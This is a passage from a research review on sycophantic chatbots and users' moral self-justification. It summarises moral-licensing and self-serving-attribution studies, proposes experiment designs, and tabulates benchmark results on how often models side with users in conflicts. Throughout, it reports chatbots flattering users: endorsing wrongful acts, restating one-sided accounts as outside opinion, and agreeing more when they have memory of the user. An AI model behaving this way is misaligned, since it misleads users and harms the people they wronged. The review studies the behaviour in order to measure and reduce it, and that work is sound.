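This gives 12 combinations (2 × 2 × 3), but the study doesn't need 12 large groups, because each comparison uses people from many combinations. With 1,200 participants, 600 people whose AI affirmed them as a person could be compared with 600 whose AI did not. The AI would approve of the act for 400 people and say nothing about it for another 400, as many as talked to each AI in the live chat. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another would take more people. The most useful of these tests is whether users accept disapproval more readily from an AI that also affirms them as a person.

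Researchers also have to check that the AI follows these instructions. They can use the measure in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which divides emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing, based on nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts. Endorsement mainly took the form of agreement with users' interpretations and moral judgements, and much less often emotional language, so raters can score it separately from warmth. Telling the model to act as a friend or a therapist changed the proportions of the three kinds of support, so the AI should keep the same persona in every condition.

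Participants would rate their discomfort again right after the chat, before answering questions about rightness or repair. If approval works through dissonance, it should reduce discomfort and most strongly sway people who were uncomfortable to begin with. If people simply trust the AI's judgment, approval should sway calm participants just as much. Some of the discomfort may be useful, though. Tom can feel bad about what he did to Dana, which gives him a reason to apologise, or feel that he is a bad person, which gives him a reason to get defensive. Asking about these feelings separately would show whether affirming him as a person removes the shame but leaves his concern for Dana.

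Even this would leave doubt about cause and effect, because people whose discomfort falls may differ from the rest in other ways. An older method addresses this problem by giving people another explanation for their unease. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that typing about personal matters on a screen makes many people tense. If discomfort about the act drives self-justification, participants who blame the screen should have less need to justify themselves, and the AI's approval should affect them less. The best-known experiment of this kind, by Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper in 1974, had ten people per group, and a chatbot study would need far more to produce a reliable result.

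Finally, participants could have the chance to write to the person they hurt and send the message if they wish, then rate their discomfort again. If the dissonance explanation is right, people whose AI approved of the act should already feel better and send fewer apologies, while people whose AI took no position should feel relief mainly after apologising. If the first group feels better but sends just as many apologies as the second, then justification doesn't replace amends, and the fourth step of the explanation fails.

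## Testing whether validation works as moral licence

Tom could also skip the apology while still believing he shouldn't have told Dana's secret. If a chatbot has told him what a good friend he usually is, he may feel that one lapse is acceptable. Psychologists call this moral licensing. People become more comfortable doing something questionable after seeing evidence of their own goodness. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, give the example of someone who volunteers at a community centre and later knowingly fails to report some income to the tax office.

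Large replications have mostly failed to find moral licensing, so it is a weaker explanation than it seemed ten years ago. But unlike the other explanations, it predicts that approval will make Tom less helpful even to people who have nothing to do with Dana.

### Credits and credentials

In one of the theory's two versions, good deeds earn moral credits that offset bad ones. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a balance sheet. If Tom drove Dana to three job interviews last year, he can admit that telling her secret was wrong and still feel that they are even.

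In the other version, a good record provides moral credentials, which change how an ambiguous act looks. Tom reasons that, since he is a loyal friend, he must have told the others out of concern rather than a liking for gossip. He no longer sees a betrayal, so he doesn't need to offset anything.

If validation works through moral credits, it should lower repair intention without changing self-perceived rightness, while if it works through moral credentials, it should change both. In the live-chat experiment, the gap between the affirming and disapproving AIs was larger for rightness than for repair, so credits can't be the whole explanation. Credentials also fit better with what chatbots write. The model that attributed two years of pretended unemployment to "a genuine desire to understand" listed no good deeds by the user, but it made the lie look better by supplying a good motive.

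### The hiring experiments

In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) asked two groups of Princeton students whether five statements about women were right or wrong. One group's statements were about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. The other group's were about "some women", which were harder to reject. Students rejected an average of 4.15 of the "most" statements and 2.49 of the "some" statements, so the first group had more opportunity to show that they weren't sexist. A third group saw no statements. All 200 students then imagined running a cement company and rated whether a job negotiating with builders suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured men.

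Men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 after the "some" statements and 4.6 after none. Women's averages hardly differed. Monin and Miller suggest that the cruder "most" statements insulted the women and put them on their guard. The researchers also found that reading sexist statements was not enough to make men favour a man. When 39 other men rated how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them, the wording had no effect on their later answers.

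In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for the others. Students who had been able to choose the woman or the Black man then leaned further than the other students towards a man for the cement job, or towards a white recruit for a police force with a racist culture (4.8 against 4.4). Choosing the best-qualified applicant seemed to be enough to license the later preference, although it is poor evidence that someone is unprejudiced.

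The third experiment tested whether a good deed works as licence only if someone else knows about it. For some students, a different experimenter handed out the second task and appeared not to know about the first. These students favoured a white recruit about as much as students who had one experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves and don't only protect their reputation. A private chat could provide that kind of licence. However, the experiment was small, with only 30 students in three groups.

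### Moral cleansing

People may also behave better after something threatens their moral self-image, an effect psychologists call moral cleansing. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, had participants write a story about themselves using either positive or negative trait words. Those who used positive words donated one fifth as much as those who used negative words.

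This comparison has the same weakness as the live chat, because the gap could come from either group. The experiment also had a group that wrote with neutral words. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) reports a licensing effect of d = 0.62 relative to that group, with an interval from −0.11 to 1.35. Each group had only 14 to 17 people and the interval includes zero, so even the original data didn't clearly show licensing.

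Cleansing could explain part of the live-chat result. The disapproving AI told participants that they had behaved badly, and they may have become more willing to apologise so that they could feel like good people again. Participants' repair intentions would then differ between the two AIs even if approval had no licensing effect. Monin and Miller describe a 1973 experiment by Dutton and Lake that makes this plausible. As in the live chat, participants received an unwelcome judgement from an outside source. Students who considered themselves unprejudiced saw false readings of their bodily reactions, which implied that they were racist. They later gave more money to a Black panhandler than students who had not received this feedback.

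### The replication record

Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 comparisons between people with a moral licence and a control group, with about 80 people in each comparison. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that many failed experiments stay unpublished and that the pooled average effect is too high.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this. They first cleaned the data from a later meta-analysis, which had counted one experiment twice, with effects above 3 when the true figure was about 0.5. They then applied two corrections. One, PET-PEESE, plots each study's effect against its standard error to estimate the effect in a study with no sampling error. The other, a selection model, estimates how much less likely researchers are to publish non-significant results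 and adjusts the average accordingly.

A newer meta-analysis by Rotella, Jung and colleagues, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, covers 115 experiments. Other researchers have repeated the original experiments with far more people. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reran the story-writing task with 105 and 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans. The multi-laboratory project Many Labs 3 repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 people. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the second hiring experiment in *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered report, which means reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected data.

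In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean that people behaved better after showing their goodness. The estimates are Cohen's d or Hedges' g, which adds a correction for small samples. Brackets contain 95% intervals where available.

| Evidence | Size | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 comparisons, 7,397 people | 0.31 |
| Kuper and Bott, uncorrected | 76 effects | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.35) |
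| Kuper and Bott, selection model | same data | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.29) |
| Kuper and Bott, PET-PEESE | same data | −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16) |
| Rotella and colleagues, uncorrected | 115 experiments, 21,770 people | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) |
| Rotella and colleagues, corrected | same data | −0.08 (−0.12 to 0.00) |
| Story-writing task, originals and replications | 5 studies | 0.07 (−0.20 to 0.35) |
| Many Labs 3 | 3,134 people | 0.15 |
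| Xiao and colleagues, ethnicity | 932 people in the whole study | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues, gender | same study | −0.50 to −0.38 |

The ranges for Xiao and colleagues show how the estimate changes with the rules for excluding participants. Kuper and Bott's two corrections give different estimates partly because each has known biases. PET-PEESE can underestimate a real effect, and the selection model's estimate is probably too high here. Kuper and Bott conclude that the average effect is very small.

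A meta-analysis can only correct the results of existing studies, whereas Donnelly and colleagues reran a random sample of licensing studies, usually with 2.5 times as many people. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing, compared with 8% in the replications. Another 72% of the replications showed no significant effect in either direction, and 20% showed the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which people who have just behaved well continue to do so. The typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one its replication found.

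All of these replications took place online, and the effect may depend on being observed. Rotella and colleagues found an uncorrected effect of 0.65 when someone could see what participants did, compared with 0.13 when nobody could. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about 0.5 with an observer and roughly zero without one. *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (2020) had already suggested that these effects rarely appear online. If people must be seen doing good before they allow themselves to behave worse, online experiments will miss the effect. But the estimate for observed behaviour comes from only 11 results with 546 people in total, and its corrected interval runs from 0 to 0.79.

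People usually talk to chatbots alone, and the live-chat participants took part online. Licensing has the least support in these settings, so it would help explain the participants' answers only if they treated the AI, or the researchers who would read the chat, as an audience.

### Praise from someone else, after the fact

Even a well-replicated licensing effect might not extend to a chatbot's praise, because people in the standard experiments get the licence from something they did, remembered doing or imagined doing. Monin and Miller contrast this with evidence of goodness that comes from someone else. Blanken and colleagues left out studies without a good deed, such as one in which participants only saw organic products. Kuper and Bott left out four experiments in which other people's good acts supplied the credentials. Most of the estimates in the table therefore don't apply directly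 to praise from a chatbot.

One experiment that Blanken and colleagues did include comes closer to testing a chatbot's validation, because participants received feedback from an outside source. Those told that they were near their goal of treating Black people as equals sat farther from a Black person than those told that they were making no progress. However, the second group may have sat closer to make up for the bad news.

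The order of events also differs, because a licence normally comes before the lapse and Tom had betrayed Dana before he opened the chatbot. The chatbot's approval could therefore license only what he does next, which is to leave Dana without an apology. To test licensing, researchers should recruit people who still have amends to make, since anyone who has already apologised has little left to excuse.

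What the chatbot praises may also matter. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review, people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how an act reflects their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. On that view, "you're a loyal friend" should make Tom more likely to apologise, because a loyal friend would, while "you drove her to three interviews" should make him less likely to. Self-affirmation theory also suggests that praising Tom's character can help, for a different reason. But across their 91 comparisons, Blanken and colleagues found no good evidence that reminders of traits and reminders of actions differ in their effects.

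### Whether approval makes people feel more moral

Approval can't work as a licence unless it first makes people think better of themselves morally. The largest experiments on chatbots and self-ratings are the three in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), writing for PsyPost, describes their designs:

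- In the first, 1,083 people talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o. The validating and challenging versions discussed gun control, as did one with no special instructions, while the control version talked about pets.
- The second used the same groups with 1,019 people and GPT-5, and moved to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.
- The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It dropped the version without instructions and split the other two, so that some chatbots argued with facts and others only validated or disagreed.

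Validated participants rated themselves further above average on traits including intelligence and empathy, but these two traits aren't equally good tests of moral licensing. Feeling cleverer gives Tom no reason to think he can skip an apology. Feeling more empathetic is closer to feeling more moral, but someone can understand exactly how Dana feels and still betray her. An average across traits can rise because of intelligence ratings alone, so the overall result doesn't show that people felt more moral. To test that, researchers need separate results for traits such as honesty, fairness and kindness.

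The link to licensing is even weaker because participants were discussing politics, so the praise was for their opinions, not for how they had treated anyone. Praise for conduct might raise moral self-ratings more, though Tom would receive it just after describing how he hurt a friend. Other evidence suggests small changes at most. Self-ratings barely moved in the three-week trial, and recalling a deliberate act of help raised scores on the Moral Self-Image Scale by only about a tenth of a point.

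Participants in these experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This helps the licensing account, because praise from an obvious flatterer would be poor evidence that one is a good person. The third experiment is less favourable to that account. One-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the chat more enjoyable. If quarrels work the same way, a chatbot would change Tom's mind by persuading him with arguments about what he did, rather than by giving him moral licence.

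### Would Tom still help a stranger?

If Tom skips the apology because the chatbot persuaded him that telling the secret was fine, his behaviour towards everyone else should stay the same. If he skips it because he feels he has already proved he is a good person, he may also do less for other people. An experiment can test which explanation fits by giving him a chance to help someone uninvolved in the quarrel.

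The researchers would randomly assign people who still have amends to make to an affirming, neutral or disapproving AI. After the chat, a different researcher would pay them an unexpected $5 bonus and ask whether they want to give any of it to an animal shelter. A charity for unemployed people would be a poor choice because it would remind Tom of Dana. The request should look like a separate matter, as in Monin and Miller's third experiment.

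The table shows what each explanation predicts for the affirming AI compared with the neutral one.

| Explanation | Self-perceived rightness | Repair intention | Gift to the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral credits | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Moral credentials | Higher | Lower | Lower, if keeping the money can look innocent |
| Self-justification, or trust in the AI's verdict | Higher | Lower | No change |
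| Moral consistency | No change or lower | Higher | Higher |

The donation has to involve real money, since promising a hypothetical one costs nothing. The lottery-prize experiment by Maier and colleagues used real donations, but its advisers discussed the donation itself, so it did not test whether approval of one act makes people less generous in another.

A fourth group would make a null result easier to interpret. These participants would talk to the neutral AI and then describe a good deed of their own, as in many licensing experiments. If they give less than the plain neutral group but affirmed participants don't, a person's own deeds can license selfishness even though a chatbot's approval can't. If neither group gives less, the setting may be a bad one for licensing. To test this, the researchers could randomly assign half of each group to decide how much to give in front of a person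 on a video call, and the other half to decide anonymously.

Participants should also rate their own honesty, fairness and kindness. A random half should do this before the request for money and the rest afterwards, in case the questions affect how much they give. The researchers should measure mood too, because approval may cheer people up, and if cheerful people give more, this could hide a licensing effect.

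The study would need about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the Many Labs effect of 0.15. Planning for the older estimate of 0.31 would suggest about 165 per group, which could be too few to detect the smaller effect. Testing whether an audience changes the effect would take even more people.

The disapproving AI condition would test for moral cleansing. Suppose people who talked to that AI gave more to the shelter and were more willing to apologise than the neutral group, while the affirmed group matched the neutral group on both. Criticism would then have made people more generous in general, and approval would have had no licensing effect.

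## Testing whether validation strengthens self-serving blame

Tom can also protect his good opinion of himself by blaming someone else. He might decide that Dana overreacted, or that his friends should have kept the news to themselves. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit when things go well and blame other people or circumstances when things go badly. A chatbot that validates Tom could strengthen this tendency, because it has only his account of Dana. Some evidence supports parts of this explanation, but validation made no detectable difference to how much people said they blamed the other person.

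### What each side leaves out

In 2004, Mezulis, Abramson, Hyde and Hankin pooled 266 studies of self-serving attribution. Coalson's honours thesis reports their average as d = 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.02), a large bias. Research on how athletes explain their wins and losses suggests a smaller bias, of about 0.6, and shows some sign of publication bias.

The bias also varies between cultures. Heine (2007) reports a meta-analysis of self-enhancement, the wider tendency to see oneself favorably. The average effect was 0.87 among Westerners, 0.52 among Asian Americans and −0.01 among East Asians. This is another reason not to assume that results from American participants hold elsewhere.

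These figures describe a bias that people bring to the chat. They don't show that validation makes it worse, and they cover good and bad events in general. For quarrels, the classic study is *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, in which Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people for two true stories, one about someone making them angry and one about making someone else angry. The same people told the two kinds of story very differently:

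| | When they had caused the anger | When they had been angered |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Meaningful and understandable | Arbitrary, gratuitous or incomprehensible |
| Its place in time | A single, closed incident | Part of a longer history |
| Its consequences | Nothing lasting | Continuing harm, loss and grievance |

People tended to leave out the history and the lasting harm when they wrote as wrongdoers, and the other person's reasons when they wrote as victims. Everyone wrote from both positions, so the contrast can't be explained by wrongdoers and victims being different sorts of people. But each person's two stories were about different quarrels, so the study can't show which side remembers more accurately. People may also have picked more serious incidents when they wrote as victims.

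Baumeister and colleagues suggest that victims often let several provocations pass before they get angry. The wrongdoer notices only the last one and thinks the anger is out of proportion. If so, Tom could describe the quarrel to a chatbot honestly and still leave out most of what matters to Dana, because he doesn't know about it.

### From one person's story to an outside opinion

The explanation is that the chatbot, with only Tom's side to go on, restates his account in more polished language, and he mistakes the result for an outside opinion. The last column of this invented example contains what Dana would have added.

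| Tom writes | The chatbot replies | Dana would have added |
|---|---|---|
| "I only told them because they were worried about her." | "You shared the news out of concern." | They weren't worried until he told them. |
| "It was one remark over dinner." | "Her reaction may seem out of proportion to a single remark." | It was the third secret of hers he had repeated that year. |
| "She won't answer my messages." | "Her silence makes it difficult for you to resolve this." | One of the friends works at a company where she had just applied. |

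The reply fairly summarizes what Tom wrote, but it is wrong about the quarrel and gives him no new information about Dana, so he has no good reason to become more certain that she overreacted. He may become more certain anyway, because he is reading his own version in someone else's words.

Even an impartial chatbot would have this problem if it judged the quarrel from Tom's account alone. It could avoid the problem by asking what Dana would say, or by telling Tom that its view depends on facts only she knows. Cautious wording isn't enough. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested how GPT, Claude and Gemini interpret ambiguous social situations. In 63 of 72 replies, the models used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still built the whole answer around one interpretation. Similarly, "may seem" in the second row of the table makes the sentence sound balanced without offering another explanation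 for Dana's anger.

A chatbot can favour the user even when it has heard both sides. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates favouritism from the effect of missing information. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as dirty dishes or an inheritance, and gave the models both parties' full accounts. They changed only which account was labelled as the user's and which came first, then asked the model to choose a side in one word. For GPT-4.1, labelling a position as the user's raised its log odds of being chosen by 9.34 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. Forced one-word answers exaggerate such figures, because models often give nearly all the probability to one word. GPT-4.1 also leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, and when told not to be sycophantic, it leaned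 against the user on average. Supplying Dana's account would therefore help only if the chatbot also weighed it fairly.

However, models don't always repeat the user's verdict. In one case in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a narrator ended their story by asking whether they were to blame. When researchers replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models tested switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A user who sounds too sure of their innocence can apparently receive blame instead of validation, at least in some stories.

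The final step, in which the user mistakes the reply for an outside opinion, has mixed support. Some live-chat participants called the affirming AI objective, but when Ibrahim and colleagues used a warning label to make such an AI seem less objective, the label had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were. Perhaps a reply doesn't have to look impartial to be persuasive. Tom may just find a well-worded account easier to believe.

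### How often the AI mentioned the other person

Cheng and colleagues looked for part of this mechanism in the live-chat transcripts. They used GPT-4o to label whether each of the AI's messages mentioned another person and whether it considered that person's perspective. The affirming AI did both less often than the disapproving AI, and it considered the other person's perspective in under 10% of its messages. The opening message was the same in both versions and the last was usually a goodbye, so the comparison depends mainly on the six messages in between.

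The labels are fairly reliable. Two experts checked 100 messages for each label. They agreed with each other on 86% of the mentions and 85% of the perspectives, and their agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 85% to 94%.

The label for considering another person's perspective is more informative than the label for mentioning another person. A message such as "Sarah was being unreasonable" counts as mentioning another person, although it would encourage the user to blame her. A message counts as considering her perspective only if it gives a reason she might feel or think differently about the situation.

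It is less clear which AI caused the gap. The Decoder reproduces two of the study's chats about uninvited siblings. In one, the affirming AI approves of the user's decision and praises how they communicated it. In the other, the disapproving AI calls the exclusion unjustified and urges the user to consider the other person's view. An AI instructed to find fault will naturally bring up the person who got hurt, so the gap could exist because the disapproving AI brought up other people's views unusually often. The three-week trial provides a better comparison because it included a neutral AI. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the affirming AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the neutral or challenging AI's.

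Neither analysis shows that leaving out the other person changed anyone's mind. The researchers chose the live-chat analysis after the fact to explore possible causes, and they didn't vary perspective-taking separately from approval. The AI that mentioned the other person more often also told users they were wrong, and that verdict alone could explain the difference in users' intention to make amends. The researchers also didn't ask live-chat participants how much they blamed the other person. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, because they now think the quarrel was nobody's fault.

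### The experiment that found no extra blame

In the three-week trial, people who used the affirming AI became slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one. Perhaps discussing their conflicts with an AI that took their side had made them think worse of the other people involved. The same researchers tested this explanation in a separate preregistered study with 1,099 people. They found that, after one conversation about a conflict scenario, the affirming AI had neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking.

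*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports this result in a footnote, without effect sizes, but the sample size roughly limits how large the effect could be. If half the participants talked to each AI, the standard error of d is about √(2/550), or 0.06. A nonsignificant estimate would then be within about 0.12 of zero, and its 95% interval would extend no further than about 0.24 from zero. An effect on blame as large as the live chat's effect on rightness, 0.63, is therefore very unlikely. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 is still possible, and the same affirming AI had effects of about that size on how people expected a talk with a friend to go.

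The comparison AI may explain why the two studies differ. If the disapproving AI's criticism caused most of the effect in the live chat, both results make sense, and validation by itself adds little self-serving blame.

The neutral AI was instructed to present several perspectives, so its users should have had an advantage in perspective-taking. In another of the team's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs, and those who used the affirming AI felt more validated and more recognised for their strengths (d = 0.73). Apparently, people don't blame the other person much more after using the affirming AI, even though they find it much more validating and it probably talks less about that person.

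The two studies also asked about different things. Suppose Tom rates his own fault at 6 out of 10 and Dana's at 2. After an affirming chat, he might lower his own rating to 3 and leave hers at 2 because he now thinks the whole thing was a misunderstanding. He would score higher on self-perceived rightness but wouldn't blame Dana more. If that is what usually happens, validation leads people to excuse themselves without blaming others more. Dana would then fare better than the self-serving explanation implies, although Tom still might not apologize.

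A third possibility is that the results differed because the AIs had different instructions. The live chat's affirming AI had to treat the user's *actions* as justified, whatever the user thought of them. The later team's affirming AI had to agree with and support the user's *views*. If Tom feels guilty and writes that Dana has every right to be angry, the first AI should tell him he did nothing wrong, while the second could agree that she has a point. If many participants already feel guilty, an AI that supports their views could make some people blame themselves more and others excuse themselves more, so the average might hardly change. To check this, researchers could ask people before the chat how they divide the blame, then see whether the AI pushes them further in the direction they already leaned.

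Whether the scenarios were real or imagined seems less important. Affirmation had its largest effects on rightness in imagined dilemmas, even though people might be expected to blame others less over a quarrel they have no stake in.

In the three-week trial, people who used the affirming AI also rated themselves slightly more favourably relative to specific people in their lives than the neutral group did (d = 0.11, p = 0.08). This difference could easily be chance, but it is the kind of change to expect if repeated, small amounts of one-sided advice gradually made users think less of the people around them.

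### Telling the story changes the storyteller

People who talk to a neutral AI also tell it their side of the quarrel, and telling it may be enough to change whom they blame. In *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time* (McGregor and Holmes, 1999), 58 students read about a quarrel between a couple, Kim and Jim, written so that both seemed about equally to blame. The students first listed details that could make either Kim or Jim look bad. Half of the students then spent 20 minutes writing a deliberately biased account as Kim's lawyer, while the other half did the same as Jim's.

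Two weeks later, the students gave their own opinion on a scale from 0 (all Jim's fault) to 15 (all Kim's fault). Kim's lawyers averaged 7.6 and Jim's lawyers 8.7. The difference is only 7% of the scale, but it appeared even though the students knew their accounts were biased and hadn't chosen which side to defend. Among the third who reread their original list of details just before answering, the gap was no smaller (8.0 against 9.2), so the effect doesn't seem to depend on forgetting the evidence for the other side. McGregor and Holmes think people remember the gist of the story they told and use it as a shortcut when they later judge fault.

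The sample was small. Because every group wrote a story, the experiment can't show whether both sets of lawyers changed their minds or only one. But in a later experiment, the researchers found a similar effect on real relationship conflicts eight weeks after people had told their stories.

If the same thing happens with chatbots, Tom starts blaming Dana more while he is still typing. The 1,099-person study couldn't detect this because people in both groups discussed their conflict, so any effect of telling the story would cancel out. A chatbot might also strengthen the effect by improving his story. McGregor and Holmes found that the shortcut depended on how good people thought their story was, and they expected a story that felt forced to have no effect or even to backfire. Tom may notice gaps in his account as he writes it, but a chatbot can hide them with a fluent summary, even if it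 never says he was right.

The experiment also suggests a remedy. Students who wrote as Jim's lawyer blamed Jim less than those who wrote as Kim's lawyer, so arguing the other person's case can apparently change how people assign blame. A chatbot could ask Tom to describe the dinner as Dana would to a friend, including what she thinks he has left out. This takes more effort than reading a sentence about her feelings, and he is less likely to dismiss arguments he came up with himself. The evidence is indirect, however, because the students weren't involved in the quarrel they judged, and blaming Jim less is not the same as taking responsibility for one's own actions.

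How a chatbot raises the other person's side probably matters too. Hodgins and Leibeskind (2003) review earlier studies in which German teachers and students responded to severe reproach with defensive accounts of what they had done. American students also recalled episodes in which harsh reproaches came with more hostile explanations. On this evidence, "How would Dana describe that evening?" should work better than "You obviously never thought about Dana". The advantage may be small with an AI, because cold criticism made people about as willing to make amends as friendly criticism did in the imagined dilemmas. A reproach from software may also be less threatening than one from the person who was hurt.

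### Separating the story from the reply

An experiment on self-serving blame needs to distinguish the effect of telling one's side from the effect of the reply. Researchers could recruit people with an unresolved quarrel and randomly assign them to five groups:

- people who answer the questions about blame without describing the quarrel at length;
- people who write their side and get no reply;
- people who write their side and get a reply that approves of what they did;
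- people who write their side and get a neutral summary that doesn't bring up the other person's perspective;
- people who write their side and then, at the AI's request, write the other person's.

Comparing people who only write with those who write nothing would show how telling the story affects blame. If people who get approval blame the other person more than those who only write, the reply has increased blame beyond the effect of writing. If people who get a neutral summary also blame the other person more, polished language may be enough to cause the increase without approval. Half of the last group could describe the quarrel as a stranger at the next table would have seen it, and the other half as the other person would. Comparing the halves would show whether an outsider's view is enough to make people take more responsibility or whether they need to argue for the person they hurt.

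Participants should rate how responsible they, the other person and circumstances were on three separate scales. If the ratings had to add up to 100%, anyone who excused themselves would seem to blame someone or something else. Participants should also describe what the other person would say happened, which tests perspective-taking better than asking whether they considered the other side. Where it is safe to contact the other person, researchers can compare this description with that person's own account and count what is missing.

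Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each group, or nearly 2,000 in all. The two halves of the last group would be too small to compare reliably unless the researchers doubled its size. They should ask about blame again two weeks later, because the storytelling effect lasted at least that long. A reply that makes no difference on the day might also affect which version of the quarrel people remember.

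## Checking whether the result carries over to ordinary chatbots and informed users

In the live-chat experiment, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat every participant's actions as justified. ChatGPT and Claude don't normally have those instructions, and their users may already have heard that chatbots flatter people. Current chatbots side with the user less consistently than the one in the experiment, so their average effect on apologies is probably smaller. Warning people about the flattery doesn't seem to help much, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

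### How an instructed flatterer differs from an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much such instructions change a model. They ran the ELEPHANT tests on four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions. The others were told to put accuracy first, to be gently supportive, or to agree with the user even if that made their answers less accurate.

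The ELEPHANT test closest to a real quarrel uses pairs of posts about the same conflict. One is by someone whom r/AmITheAsshole cleared of blame, and the other retells the conflict from the opposing side. The tested model judges whether each writer was in the wrong, and if it clears both, it has probably sided with whoever was writing. For the other two columns in the table, a language model judged whether replies validated the user and whether they accepted the user's description of the situation without questioning it.

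| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Cleared both sides | Accepted the user's framing | Validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 19% | 20% | 50% |
| None | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| Be gently supportive | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Agree, even at the expense of accuracy | 63% | 72% | 94% |

Without instructions, the model gave verdicts close to the accurate version's, but its tone was closer to that of the flattering versions. Verdicts are the better comparison because the two AIs in the live chat had the same polite tone. Judged by its verdicts, an ordinary chatbot is a much milder version of the affirming AI.

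The default models of 2025 approved of the poster's conduct in about half of the Reddit cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. If each approving reply has the same effect, a chatbot that approves half the time will lower people's average intention to make amends about half as much as one that always approves.

For their experiment on decisions, John Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was leaning towards than against it, but none was as one-sided as the chatbot they had told to make users feel confident. They found no trend in one-sidedness since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77). The messages were about choices such as how much to invest, so models could still have become better or worse at handling quarrels.

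### Websites, programming interfaces and memory

Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection for programmers, but most people use the company's website or app, which often adds hidden instructions and safety features. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran ELEPHANT both ways on four chatbots in spring 2026.

| Chatbot | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, website | Accepted framing, API | Accepted framing, website |
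|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% | 45% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cleared both sides roughly twice as often on their websites as through the API, while DeepSeek did so about half as often on its website. The study can't show which features of the websites caused these differences. They mean that a laboratory test using the API can miss about half the flattery the public encounters, or overstate it.

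When a chatbot clears both sides of a conflict, it clears the side at fault, so on these figures the websites sided with the person whom Reddit would blame in at least 21% to 45% of conflicts. Some of those verdicts may not be flattery, though. The chatbots had to choose between "in the wrong" and "not in the wrong" without giving an explanation, so a model that judged neither person's conduct to be terrible would clear both.

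The true framing rates are probably well below those in the table. Two people checked 100 of the replies, and one found that 31% accepted the user's framing while the other found 36%, whereas the AI judge had counted 53%. The figures for clearing both sides don't have this problem, because they come straight from the chatbots' one-word verdicts.

Such results also go out of date quickly. On 5 May, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model, so they had to select the old model manually. They also describe an earlier audit in which Kirgis and colleagues rated how intensely ChatGPT praised users in long conversations, out of a maximum of 3. GPT-4o, the model in the live chat, averaged 1.66, and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Open praise seems to have become rarer since the live-chat model, but a chatbot can excuse Tom for telling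 Dana's secret without praising him.

Memory could have the opposite effect. The AI in the live chat started with no information about the participant, whereas a chatbot used at home may have access to months of past conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with messages whose claims mostly needed correction or qualification. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Adding a past conversation also raised it, even when it was someone else's, while adding a long neutral text lowered it slightly. The users were invented and the researchers wrote the messages to provoke agreement, so the increase in everyday use could be smaller.

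### What real conversations contain

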